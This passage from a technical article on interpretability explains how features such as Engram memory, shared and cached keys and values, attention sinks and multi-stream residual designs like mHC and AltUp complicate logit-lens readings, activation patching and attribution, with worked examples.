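Two other measurements address whether Engram does what early layers would otherwise do. Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final one. The Engram models' predictions were closer to the final one than those of a model without the memory, especially in the early blocks. They also used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs, and found that layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to about layer 12 of the comparison model.

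Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is functionally equivalent to adding depth. The measurements are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. A layer can match the output more closely under the lens because it has done more of the computation or because it represents the result in directions closer to the output's. A tuned lens would help distinguish the two. The alignment test used only the last tokens of named entities, where a table of phrases should help most, so ordinary tokens might show a smaller shift.

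Cheng and colleagues also plotted the gate's values, which were high at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Engram-27B computes eight gates per token, one for each of four streams in each of two modules, and the plots show the ones that best matched recognizable phrases. They note that some streams had no interpretable pattern.

An experiment on the memory's placement gives clearer evidence that the gate needs context. In a 12-layer model with one Engram module, loss was lower with the module at layer 2 than at layer 1, where the stream has not yet been through any attention. A plain embedding does not use context, so this reason for placing the module after attention would not apply to it. Loss was also higher when the module was placed deeper than layer 2.

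### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Features and embeddings added partway through the network change what one can infer from a logit lens reading, though the lens's arithmetic still holds because it reads whatever is in the stream. A reading at block l omits all later writes, including later embedding lookups. If the lens or a probe finds no trace of the current token at block 20 of Gemma 4 E2B, the model may still use the token's identity in block 21, because that block receives it from the embedding table.

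Lens results can also depend on where the hook is placed. At an image position in Qwen3-VL, the lens can give different results for the output of block 1 and the input to block 2, although no component runs between them. When a model adds the initial embedding again, the lens result can shift back toward what that embedding decodes to, and an analyst might attribute the shift to the preceding block.

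Sparse autoencoders also work on the total stream and do not need a list of writes. The Hugging Face user rhizomatous released a set called *gemma-loupe*, with one autoencoder for each of the 35 blocks of Gemma 4 E2B and 49,152 features per block. Each was trained on the stream after its block, which by Raschka's description already contains that block's p_l. A feature at block 20 that responds to a particular token could therefore be detecting the vector that block 20 just added, or information that has been in the stream since the first block. Zeroing p_l in block 20 and checking whether the feature stays active would distinguish the two.

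The same ambiguity affects connections between features. A graph that links features at block 19 to features at block 20 has no node for information that enters through the table, so it may show that information as coming from earlier features that happen to correlate with it. The graph needs a separate node for p_l.

Later lookups could also make an autoencoder look better than it is. A common test replaces the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. If the reconstruction loses the token's identity, the tables in later blocks can supply it again, and the test will understate how much information the reconstruction lost. One could estimate this effect by repeating the test with the later p_l terms held at their average values.

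In Qwen3-VL, an autoencoder trained on the output of one of the first three blocks would not fit the vectors that the next block reads at image positions, because those vectors also contain the added features. Training it on the next block's input would cover those features if the training data contained images.

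## Shared, inserted and reused keys and values

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. In the designs covered so far, each value comes from the residual stream entering the head's own layer, except in cross-attention, where values come from an encoder. Some models take values from a different layer or from trained parameters, and during generation the values can be out of date. The head's output still adds exactly to the residual stream, so the reconstruction check passes, but an analyst who traces that output back may identify the wrong source.

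### What the cache stores

When a language model generates text, each new token attends to the earlier ones. Instead of recomputing the earlier tokens' keys and values at every step, the model keeps them in a KV cache and processes only the newest token. Let x_j^l be the normalized stream that attention in layer l reads at token j. For one head:

```
k_j = x_j^l W_K^l       v_j = x_j^l W_V^l       stored when the model processes token j
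write at token i = Σ A_ij · v_j W_O^l           over tokens j up to i
```

The weights A_ij come from comparing token i's query with the stored keys. Once k_j and v_j are in the cache, later tokens no longer use the stream that produced them. A change to the stream at token j therefore reaches later tokens only if the model recomputes the stored entries.

To test whether a head's values come from its own layer, one can multiply the recorded x_j^l by W_V^l, apply any norm the model uses on values, and compare the result with the values that attention used.

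### Layers that share keys and values

*Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention* (2024) describes a design in which only some layers compute keys and values and the others reuse those of an earlier layer. The reusing layers keep their own queries, softmax weights and output matrices, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If layer l uses the entries of source layer s, then:

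```
attention score   ∝  ( x_i^l W_Q^l ) · ( x_j^s W_K^s )
write at token i  =  Σ A_ij · x_j^s W_V^s W_O^l
```

The purpose is to save memory. Raschka, in *kv sharing*, estimates that sharing saves Gemma 4 E2B about 2.7 GB on a 128,000-token context. The source layer varies between designs. The first three rows of this table follow *A Systematic Study of Cross-Layer KV Sharing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2024), and the last follows Hugging Face's *Gemma3n*, a documentation page:

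| Design | Layers that reuse entries | Source of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer attention | The rest of each group of adjacent layers | The group's bottom layer |
| YOCO ("You Only Cache Once") | The top half | The middle layer |
| Layer-Condensed KV Cache | All or most layers | The top layer |
| Gemma 3n | The last 15 of 35, by default | The last earlier layer of the same type |

In the Layer-Condensed design, a head in the first layer can read what the last blocks wrote at an earlier token, so tracing the head's input to its source leads to higher layers instead of lower ones.

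Gemma 3n has local attention layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, and global layers, which attend to the whole context. Every fifth layer is global. Counting from zero, layers 20 to 34 reuse keys and values from earlier layers. The 12 local layers in that range use those of layer 18, and the three global layers use those of layer 19. The numbers differ between versions, so it is best to read them from the configuration. In a 30-layer Gemma 3n configuration on Hugging Face, 10 layers reuse keys and values, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 20 of 35 for Gemma 4 E2B and 18 of 42 for E4B.

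Suppose a local head in layer 30 of Gemma 3n copies information from an earlier token, and a researcher wants to know which component wrote that information. Decomposing the stream that enters layer 30 would credit the writes of layers 18 to 29 at the earlier token, although the copied value cannot contain any of them. A circuit graph that directly connects every attention layer to the keys and values of every later one has 595 such connections, but 132 of them (22%) do not exist in Gemma 3n. The corresponding connections through queries all exist, because each layer computes its queries from its own input.

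Sharing also affects activation patching at earlier tokens. In Gemma 3n, no layer after 19 computes keys or values, so nothing that layers 20 to 34 write at one token can reach a later token. Patching an earlier token's stream after layer 19 therefore has exactly zero effect on later predictions. This follows from the architecture, whereas in an ordinary transformer, a zero effect from some layer onward would suggest that the model had finished moving information out of that token. Heads in Gemma 3n's layers 20 to 34 may still be reading the token through the keys and values from layers 18 and 19.

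### Weight matrices and ablations under sharing

Researchers often study an attention head using only its weights. The product W_V W_O shows what the head writes when it attends to a given input, and the product of W_Q and the transpose of W_K shows which inputs it attends to. When layers share keys and values, both products have to combine matrices from two layers.

In Gemma 3n, the layers that share keys and values use only a query projection. According to comments in vLLM's code, the original checkpoints still contain key and value matrices for these layers, which vLLM discards when it loads the model. A script that reads the checkpoint directly can mistakenly multiply one of these unused matrices by the layer's output matrix. The result has the right shape but describes a computation the model never performs.

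Google DeepMind reports that the global layers of the larger Gemma 4 models reuse keys as values, although those of E2B and E4B do not. In the larger models, changing the shared projection therefore alters both where later tokens attend and what they copy.

Ablating a source layer can mean zeroing its attention output or zeroing its stored values. Suppose attention in layer 18 adds 1 to a logit, and attention in layer 23 adds 2 using layer 18's values. Leaving aside indirect effects, zeroing layer 18's attention output lowers the logit by 1, because layer 23 can still use the stored values. Zeroing the stored values lowers it by 3. An analyst who zeroes only the attention output could conclude that layer 18 matters little.

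Many heads can depend on one stored vector. Many models also share keys and values among heads within a layer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as dividing the heads into groups, each with one set of keys and values. Gemma 3n has eight query heads and two sets per layer by default, so four heads use each set. Thirteen layers, including layer 18 itself, use layer 18's keys and values, so changing one of its two sets affects 52 heads.

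### Values mixed in from the first layer

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, add the first layer's values to those of later layers. With λ₁ and λ₂ as fixed or learned numbers for layer l:

```
v_j = λ₁ · x_j^1 W_V^1  +  λ₂ · x_j^l W_V^l

write at token i = Σ A_ij · ( λ₁ · x_j^1 W_V^1  +  λ₂ · x_j^l W_V^l ) W_O^l
```

Since x_j^1 is the normalized token embedding, part of every head's write comes directly from the embedding of the token it attends to. Describing the write correctly requires two weight products, W_V^1 W_O^l and W_V^l W_O^l, each with its own input and multiplier. Patching the stream at token j just before layer l changes only the part of the value computed with W_V^l, much as patching the first block's input does not change the copied embeddings and per-layer embeddings described in the previous section.

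The first layer's values can be weighted more heavily than a layer's own. Zhou and colleagues trained 8-layer models with 82 million parameters and measured their loss on held-out text. An ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.739. Adding twice the first layer's values to the layer's own reduced this to 2.700, and adding five times the first layer's values in only the last three layers reduced it to 2.687. If the two kinds of value projected equally onto an output direction, a tracing method that left out the first layer's values in that last model would miss five-sixths of what those three layers copy.

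In SVFormer, every layer uses only the first layer's values, so what a head copies from a token depends on the token's identity, not its context. Patching the stream at an earlier token can affect later tokens only by changing the keys, and therefore the attention weights. With those weights frozen, each attention write splits exactly into contributions from individual token embeddings, which makes SVFormer unusually easy to trace. It needed 12.2% more parameters to match an ordinary transformer's loss.

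Implementations differ. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) used a single learned λ for the first layer's share and 1 − λ for the layer's own. λ starts at 0.5 and changes during training, so its trained value has to come from the checkpoint. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) describes an earlier variant, SkipV1Former, that replaces half of each deeper layer's value heads with first-layer ones, so heads in the same layer need different equations.

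### Entries that no token produced

Prefix tuning adapts a model without changing its weights. It trains a set of key and value vectors and places them before the prompt in each layer's cache. A head's write then includes terms for these inserted entries:

```
write at token i = Σ A_ij · v_j W_O   +   Σ A_ip · v_p W_O
                   over tokens j          over inserted entries p
```

The vector v_p is a trained constant that doesn't depend on any token or earlier component, so credit for the second sum stops at v_p. A method that divides attention among tokens alone will omit this sum. If it also rescales the tokens' weights to add up to 1, it will credit the tokens with weight that went to the prefix. The extra entries can also make the column numbers in an attention table differ from the token positions. With 20 inserted entries, column 25 refers to token 5, counting both from zero.

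Cache steering changes existing entries instead of inserting new ones. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used it to make small models reason step by step. They ran pairs of prompts whose worked examples either did or did not include reasoning, and averaged the differences between the keys and values at the last token. After the model had processed a new prompt, they added multiples of these averages to the stored entries of one token in every layer:

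```
k_j  ←  k_j + c_k S_k          v_j  ←  v_j + c_v S_v
```

The change to the value adds a separate term, A_ij · c_v S_v W_O, to each later write. The change to the key alters the attention weights and so affects every term. Unlike a vector added to the stream, an edit in layer 5 does not alter the same token's entries in layer 6, because the model has already computed them, but it does affect the entries of tokens generated afterwards.

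Cache steering raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 74.3% to 79.3% on a test of science questions, but lowered it from 68.5% to 67.2% on a test of math problems. To explain the improvement, a researcher might save the generated answers and run each full text through the model in a single pass to record its activations. That pass would compute a new cache without the steering edits. The researcher would then have the unsteered model's activations on the steered model's answers, and could not detect the mistake from the recordings alone.

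### Compressed and evicted caches

To save more memory, some software removes tokens from the cache or stores approximate entries. In sliding-window attention, for example, the cache holds only the most recent tokens. The two changes alter a head's write in different ways:

```
after eviction:      Σ A'_ij · v_j W_O       over the tokens that remain, with weights that sum to 1
after compression:   Σ A~_ij · v~_j W_O      where v~_j is the approximate value
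```

Eviction increases the weights on the remaining tokens, so it is not the same as deleting one term from the sum. Suppose a head attends to tokens A, B and C with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their values contribute 4, 2 and 0 to a logit per unit of weight. Before normalization, the weights are 2, 1 and 1. There are several ways to remove token A:

| Treatment of A | Weights on A, B and C | Head's contribution |
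|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Evicted or masked | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Value set to zero | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Key and value set to zero | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 |

Direct logit attribution assigns 2 of the 2.5 logits to A, which matches the effect of zeroing A's value. A token with a zero key still receives attention, because its score is zero and softmax turns a zero score into a positive weight.

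*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) separately tested masking and zeroing stored keys, values or both. The masking control hid the same number of tokens in an unrelated span. The paper notes that late interventions leave earlier computation intact. If token B attended to token A earlier, B's cache entries may still carry A's content after A is evicted. Evicting a token can therefore show whether the model still needs to read it directly, but not whether the model still uses information from it.

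Compression can also move the source of a value to another layer. *BellowsKV* (2026) compresses the caches of several layers into one stored vector. It describes an earlier method, MiniCache, that merges the entries of adjacent layers. In MiniCache, each layer keeps its own vector lengths but uses a blend of the two layers' directions. When the model generates the next token, a head in the lower layer therefore reads directions that depend partly on the stream one layer above it. An analysis of the uncompressed model would miss this, so describing the compressed model requires recording the values after the software has expanded them.

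### Patching a past token during generation

The researcher's own intervention can also make a cache out of date. In a simple example, a model has two attention layers, no norms or MLPs, and a stream that is a single number. The text so far is a prompt token P and a generated token Q, and the model is about to process a third token, R. The embeddings are 4 for P and 0 for Q and R.

In the first layer, Q copies P's number, so Q's stream becomes 4, and attention adds nothing at P or R. In the second layer, R attends equally to P and Q and copies their numbers. It receives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, which is also the logit. Suppose the researcher changes P's hidden state from 4 to 0 just before the model processes R:

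| What the researcher updates | Value stored for P | Value stored for Q | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P's hidden state only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P's hidden state and its stored entries | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Everything from P onward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stored values are those of the second layer. Changing only P's hidden state has no effect, because R reads the cache. This result could be mistaken for evidence that P does not matter. Recomputing P's cache entries gives half of the full effect, since Q still carries what it copied from the original P. Measuring how a different P affects the whole computation requires rerunning everything from P onward.

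The third row can still be useful because it isolates what R reads directly from P, but reporting it as P's total effect is an error. A full rerun also requires deciding whether to keep the generated text, Q, fixed. Keeping Q fixed measures the effect on the model's internal computation, while generating it again also includes any change in wording.

Hooks can cause the same problem without warning. In a cached generation step, the model processes only the newest token, so a hook has no past positions to change. A hook that selects the last position patches the final prompt token on the first pass, then a different generated token at every later step. Cutting the cache back to just before the patched token and recomputing from there avoids both problems, as does turning the cache off and applying the patch at the same absolute position in every pass.

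### When cached and uncached runs disagree

In exact arithmetic, an ordinary transformer gives the same output with or without a cache. But cached and uncached runs can add numbers in a different order and so round differently. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two kinds of run in three models on math questions. In FP16, a 16-bit format, the chosen token differed 1.03–1.15% of the time. In 32-bit arithmetic it never differed, which is good evidence that rounding was the cause.

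The larger FP16 comparison is harder to interpret. All 31,500 pairs of generated texts diverged, and the cached run scored higher in eight of nine conditions. For example, when Mistral always chose the most likely token, the cached run scored 6.6% against 2.0%. Rounding does not obviously explain why one run would score higher so consistently. The average divergence between the two runs' predictions was also about 100 times as large as in the FP16 half of the precision test, though some of that could come from comparing texts that had already diverged.

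Chodavarapu and Xu also copied hidden states from the cached run into the uncached one at the first generation step. Patching all layers at once did not bring the outputs closer together, so they concluded by elimination that the cache carries the difference. They acknowledge that patching the cache itself would be better evidence. An uncached model recomputes every state at each step, so a patch at the first step would disappear by the second unless it had already changed a token, which could also explain their result.

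A small difference can change a result when two tokens are almost tied. The TransformerLens developers' notes describe a case in Bamba, which combines attention with state-space layers. The cached and uncached runs differed by 0.019 at the attention layer, while the two leading tokens were 0.0027 apart, and the output changed. The test model was tiny and had random weights, so near-ties were probably more common than in a trained model. Patching effects can also be this small, so the baseline and patched runs should use the same cache setting.

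Software errors can cause much larger differences. In April 2026, *Fix Gemma4 use_cache=False producing bad logits* (Charly21r) reported that Gemma 4 produced garbage in Hugging Face's Transformers library when the cache was off. The library used the cache to pass shared keys and values between layers. Without it, the layers that should have reused them computed their own, using projections that the model does not normally use. A later release no longer relied on the cache for sharing.

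This error could easily affect interpretability work, because researchers often turn the cache off when they record a single pass. The reconstruction check would pass, since the faulty writes still sum to the residual stream. Recomputing each layer's values from its own input would also show agreement, because the faulty code computed them the same way. Comparing the logits with those of a cached run would reveal the error.

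An error in Qwen3.5 had the opposite pattern. Some of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a running state instead of a list of keys and values. According to Transformers' *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, these layers ignored the stored state and restarted from zero whenever the model processed several new tokens in one pass. If a researcher had cached a long prompt and then run a multi-token question after it, the linear-attention layers would have processed the question without the prompt's stored state. Generating one token at a time worked correctly, so a test that only did this would have missed the error.

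### Learned attention sinks

In an ordinary head, the attention weights add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to copy. Many models deal with this by putting most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead give each head a learned number s that competes with the tokens in the softmax but has no value vector. With z_ij for the attention score:

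```
A_ij = exp(z_ij) / ( exp(s) + Σ exp(z_ik) )        sum over tokens k
write at token i = Σ A_ij · v_j W_O
```

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1, and the rest goes to the sink, which adds nothing to the output. When every real token's score is much lower than s, the head's output is close to zero. The output is still an exact sum over tokens if the analyst uses the weights as the model computed them.

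Suppose the head in the eviction example also had a sink with exp(s) = 4. The weights on A, B and C would be 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, with 0.5 on the sink, and the head would contribute 1.25 logits instead of 2.5. An analyst who recomputed the weights from queries and keys with an ordinary softmax would get 2.5, twice the real contribution. They would get the same wrong answer if they rescaled the recorded weights to sum to 1, which they might do to pass a library test that expects that sum.

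The size of the error depends on how much weight the sink takes, so it varies between heads and tokens, and no single factor can correct it. The error can also change the ranking of heads, because it is largest for those that are almost switched off. Comparing the sum of the recomputed head outputs with the recorded attention write reveals the error.

A sink also breaks a common simplification of the weights. If the value projection has a bias b, every value includes b. In an ordinary head the attention weights sum to 1, so the bias contributes the same vector, b W_O, at every position, and an analyst can move it into the layer's output bias. With a sink, the contribution is b W_O times the total weight on real tokens, so it changes with the context. In the example it would be half as large.

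## Several residual streams with learned mixing

Some recent models keep several residual streams at each token position and learn how to move information between them. The final state is still an exact sum of component outputs, but each output's weight in that sum depends on which streams receive it, how later layers mix those streams, and how the model combines them at the end.

### Reading, writing and mixing

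*Hyper-Connections* (2024) proposed this design as an alternative to the ordinary residual connection, partly to let the network adjust the strength of connections between layers. Let X_l be a matrix whose n rows are the streams before sublayer l, where a sublayer is one attention layer or one MLP. Let F be the sublayer's computation, including its input norm. Then:

```
X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_postᵀ F( H_pre X_l )
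```

The n numbers in H_pre are read weights, which combine the streams into one vector of normal width for F. The n numbers in H_post are write weights, which scale F's output separately for each stream. H_res is an n-by-n matrix, called the mixer below, that replaces each stream with a weighted combination of all the streams. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, the update is the ordinary pre-norm update.

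Each component therefore produces one output vector, and the model adds a multiple of it to each of the n streams. The model computes all three sets of weights from the token's current streams and learned constants, so attributing the output to components requires treating the weights as frozen coefficients.

The original design does not stop a long product of mixers from growing. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that such products amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose training loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes each mixer doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. It also keeps the read weights between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2.

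### Unrolling the recursion

Write M_l for the mixer at sublayer l, q_l for the column of write weights and z_l for the output of F. Applying the update repeatedly gives:

```
X_1 = M_0 X_0 + q_0 z_0
X_2 = M_1 M_0 X_0 + M_1 q_0 z_0 + q_1 z_1

X_K = (M_(K-1) ··· M_0) X_0  +  Σ (M_(K-1) ··· M_(l+1)) q_l z_l      l = 0 ... K−1
```

After a sublayer writes to the residual streams, every later mixer multiplies that write. In a model with 43 layers, and so 86 sublayers, the first attention write passes through 85 mixers.

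This is easier to handle than post-norm, because a mixer combines whole streams and never changes the coordinates within a vector. Each stream ends up holding z_l times some number. If the model's readout combines the final streams with weights w, each component has a single multiplier:

```
c_l = w (M_(K-1) ··· M_(l+1)) q_l

vector entering the final norm = c_emb h_0 + Σ c_l z_l
```

Direct logit attribution then works as usual, with u·z_l multiplied by c_l. If we replace w with the read weights of a later sublayer and stop the product at that sublayer, we get how much of z_l it reads.

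For the embedding, c_emb is the sum of the readout weights. The model starts with n copies of h_0, and a mixer whose rows sum to 1 leaves identical copies unchanged, so each final stream contains h_0 exactly once.

### When the total across streams is useful

The columns of a doubly stochastic mixer also sum to 1, so whatever leaves one stream arrives in the others. With 1ᵀ for a row of n ones, which adds up the streams:

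```
1ᵀ M_l = 1ᵀ

1ᵀ X_(l+1) = 1ᵀ M_l X_l + (1ᵀ q_l) z_l = 1ᵀ X_l + s_l z_l

1ᵀ X_K = n h_0 + Σ s_l z_l          s_l = the sum of the write weights in q_l
```

The mixers do not appear in the total, so it behaves like a single residual stream in which each component's output is multiplied by a factor s_l. In a four-stream model, s_l lies between 0 and 8. Because the write weights depend on the input, s_l must be taken from the recorded run.

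The total across streams is directly useful for attribution if the model's readout adds or averages the streams. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) describes search models in which both output heads average all the streams, and another version in which each head averages only half of them. In that second version, the total over each half is not a clean sum, because the mixers can move content from one half to the other.

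DeepSeek-V4, the best-known model with mHC, weights its streams instead of averaging them. According to the design notes of MindStudio, a set of developer tools, its readout computes the weights with a norm, a linear map and a sigmoid, then takes a weighted sum. NVIDIA's documentation places this step before the final RMSNorm and output matrix. The unweighted total of the streams is still a sum of scaled writes, but the output matrix never receives that total, so the attribution needs c_l rather than s_l.

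Even with an averaging readout, the conservation result is only as accurate as the normalization. mHC computes each mixer with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the columns and the rows. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, each ending with the rows, so the row sums equal 1 apart from rounding, but the column sums are only close to 1.

These errors compound over depth. In the 27-billion-parameter mHC model, the largest column sum of a product of mixers was about 1.6. A write that entered only the corresponding stream would count about 1.6 times in the later total instead of once. Because each row sums to exactly 1, the column sums still average 1, so writes to the other three streams would count about 0.8 times on average.

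Computing the multiplier c_l from the recorded mixers avoids this error. Some variants avoid it by construction. For example, mHC-lite builds each mixer as a weighted average of permutation matrices, so the rows and columns all sum to exactly 1. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sinkhorn version that normalizes the columns last, which preserves the total but lets the copies of the embedding drift.

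In vLLM's code, entry (i, j) of the stored matrix carries stream i into stream j, whereas the equation above puts the destination first. Using the stored matrix without transposing it would therefore mix the streams incorrectly. Checking row and column sums would not catch this error, because the transpose of a doubly stochastic matrix is also doubly stochastic. Comparing X_(l+1) with M_l X_l + q_l z_l would reveal it unless M_l were symmetric.

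### A two-stream example

The two-dimensional example can be extended to two streams, A and B, which both start as the embedding, (1, 0). Attention reads their average and outputs (1, 2). Its write weights are 2 for A and 0 for B, the limits of the range mHC allows, so A becomes (3, 4) and B stays at (1, 0).

The MLP also reads the average, (2, 2), so its neuron outputs 1 and the MLP outputs (3, −1), as before. The mixer keeps 75% of each stream and adds 25% of the other, which turns A into (2.5, 3) and B into (1.5, 1). The MLP's write weights are 0 for A and 2 for B, so A stays at (2.5, 3) and B becomes (7.5, −1).

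The table shows projections onto the output direction (1, 1), without a final norm. The second-to-last column uses a readout that averages the streams, and the last column uses one that weights A by 0.25 and B by 0.75.

| Term | Stream A | Stream B | Average | Weighted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| MLP | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.25 |

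The streams add up to (10, 2), which is twice the final stream of the original example, so the average gives the same contributions as before: 1, 3 and 2. With the weighted readout, the MLP contributes more than attention. A researcher who simply added up the component outputs would get 6 instead of 6.25, an error of only 4%, but would rank the two components in the wrong order.

The ordinary reconstruction check fails here even with correct hooks, because the mixer changes stream A from (3, 4) to (2.5, 3) although the MLP writes nothing to it. The check has to apply the recorded mixer to the old streams before comparing.

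The read weights can also change which components read each other's output. If the MLP read only stream B, its input would be (1, 0), without any of attention's write, as in a parallel block. In an mHC model, this can vary from token to token.

### Which large models have several streams

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mHC models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both have four streams, as does the later V4.1-Flash. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related designs in two other recent models. Tencent's Hy4-preview has four-stream "identity" hyper-connections, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has input-dependent gates across four branches.

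If the name means that Hy4-preview's mixers are fixed to the identity matrix, they never move a write from one stream to another. Each stream is then the embedding plus the sum of all component outputs, each multiplied by its write weight for that stream, with no products of mixing matrices to track.

V4.1-Flash differs from V4 in when it computes the read weights. Raschka explains that each sublayer in V4.1-Flash uses read weights produced by the previous sublayer, and that the readout reuses the last set instead of having its own. Patching the streams just before a sublayer therefore leaves that sublayer's read weights unchanged in V4.1-Flash but can change them in V4.

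### AltUp and LAuReL in Gemma 3n

Gemma 3n has four streams of a different kind. Its AltUp ("alternating updates") design runs attention and the MLP on only one of them, the active stream, and updates the others cheaply. A second addition, LAuReL ("learned augmented residual layer"), supplements the residual connection with a small learned map. In the model's public code, a layer computes the following, where a and f are the attention and MLP outputs after their output norms:

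```
P    = X + C X                       predict all four streams
p    = active stream of P,   x̂ = norm(p)
r    = x̂ + norm( B A x̂ )             LAuReL; A and B are small matrices
y    = ( p + a + r ) / √2 + f
X'_s = P_s + k_s ( y − p )           correct each stream s
```

The layer then adds its per-layer embedding term to the three inactive streams. The coefficients in C and k depend on the input, and the columns of the mixer I + C need not sum to 1, so the total across streams has no special meaning.

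A hook on attention's output norm records a, but stream s receives a multiplied by k_s/√2. The MLP's output is not divided by √2, so leaving out this factor makes attention's contribution look 41% too large relative to the MLP's in the same layer.

LAuReL also makes it ambiguous how much credit an old write should get. Dividing p by √2 shrinks everything already in the active stream, but r contains a normalized copy of the same content. If LAuReL is treated as a component with its own write, only 3% of an early write survives ten layers, with C set to 0 and k to 1 for simplicity. Much more can survive if the norm's scale is frozen and credit passes through the copy, although both methods give the same total.

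At the readout, the model multiplies each inactive stream by its own learned matrix, rescales the result to match the active stream, and averages all four streams. A component's output can reach the logits through several matrices, so a single multiplier like c_l can't describe its contribution. A logit lens applied to the active stream alone leaves out three of the four terms in the average.

### Attention over earlier layers

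Another design lets each sublayer choose among the earlier outputs directly. Raschka describes Attention Residuals, which apply learned attention weights to earlier sublayers' outputs at the same token. In simplified form, with β for the weights:

```
input to sublayer l = β_l0 h_0 + Σ β_lk z_k        over earlier sublayers k
```

Each sublayer's input is an exact weighted sum of earlier outputs, but each sublayer has its own weights. One sublayer might give an earlier output a weight of 0.6 and the next might give it 0.1. The difference between their inputs then doesn't equal the first sublayer's output, so the usual check fails at every layer. The right check recomputes each input from the recorded outputs and weights.

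Patching the input to one sublayer changes what that sublayer computes, but later sublayers can still receive all the earlier outputs unchanged. To remove a component's influence on everything after it, one has to replace its stored output. Direct logit attribution requires the weights that the final readout uses, which can differ from those of any sublayer.

### Ablating and rescuing streams

Researchers have only recently begun to test what the separate streams contain. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams. They first compared the streams using centered kernel alignment, the similarity measure used in the Engram study. In the middle layers, the streams fell into two groups, with stream 0 resembling stream 2 and stream 1 resembling stream 3.

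They then tested whether similar streams could replace each other. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence, which shows how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the normal run. They restored one of the two from the normal run and measured the divergence again. Throughout, they held the mixing matrices at their recorded values. The recovery score is:

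```
recovery = 1 − KL( one stream restored ) / KL( both streams zeroed )
```

The table gives the average recovery over layers, in percent:

| Streams zeroed | Lower-numbered stream restored | Higher-numbered stream restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 (similar) | 80.61 | 74.78 |
| 1 and 3 (similar) | 66.56 | 82.42 |
| 0 and 1 | 84.40 | 58.69 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14 | 66.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47 | 81.10 |
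| 2 and 3 | 72.80 | 71.51 |

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 recovered most of the damage, which Peng and colleagues call functional redundancy. Streams 1 and 3 were also similar, but restoring stream 3 recovered 15.86 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. Streams 2 and 3 belong to different similarity groups, yet restoring them recovered nearly equal amounts (72.80% and 71.51%), so similarity was a poor guide to whether one stream could replace another.

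The claim of redundancy is less certain. Restoring one stream at the layer of the ablation is the same as zeroing only the other, so the scores compare the KL divergence from zeroing one stream with that from zeroing both. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams shifted the logits equally in the same direction, zeroing both would produce about four times the divergence of zeroing one. Restoring either would then recover about 75%, even though the model was using both. The scores for streams 0 and 2 are close to 75%.

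The design also guarantees some redundancy in early layers. All four streams start as copies of the embedding. As long as they remain nearly identical, zeroing one mostly changes the length of the vector that a sublayer reads, and the sublayer's input normalization removes most of that change.

In a separate test, Peng and colleagues patched single streams with activations from a prompt with one word replaced. Streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2's effect stayed strong into the middle layers. The team measured changes in the whole output distribution because the model passed their knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

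### Whether one stream dominates

Smaller models show a stronger imbalance. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained models with about 120 and 360 million parameters, mostly using mHC-lite with four streams. In their main example, one stream supplied most of what the sublayers read and received most of what they wrote. It also grew much longer than the others. After the earliest layers, the mixers stayed close to the identity matrix.

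They also trained sparse crosscoders, which represent all four streams with one shared set of features. In the earliest layers, most features had their longest decoder vector in stream 3. From layer 4 onward, most had it in stream 2. A longer stream needs longer decoder vectors to reconstruct it, which weakens this evidence because the measure could partly repeat the finding about length.

To test whether mixing mattered, Alimaskina and colleagues trained models in which only every sixth mixer was learned and the rest were fixed to the identity. On held-out text of the type used in training, perplexity, where lower is better, changed from 26.22 to 25.93 for the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 for the larger one. On another dataset, however, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15. By contrast, Xie and colleagues had found that the mixer accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027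 total improvement in loss from ordinary hyper-connections.

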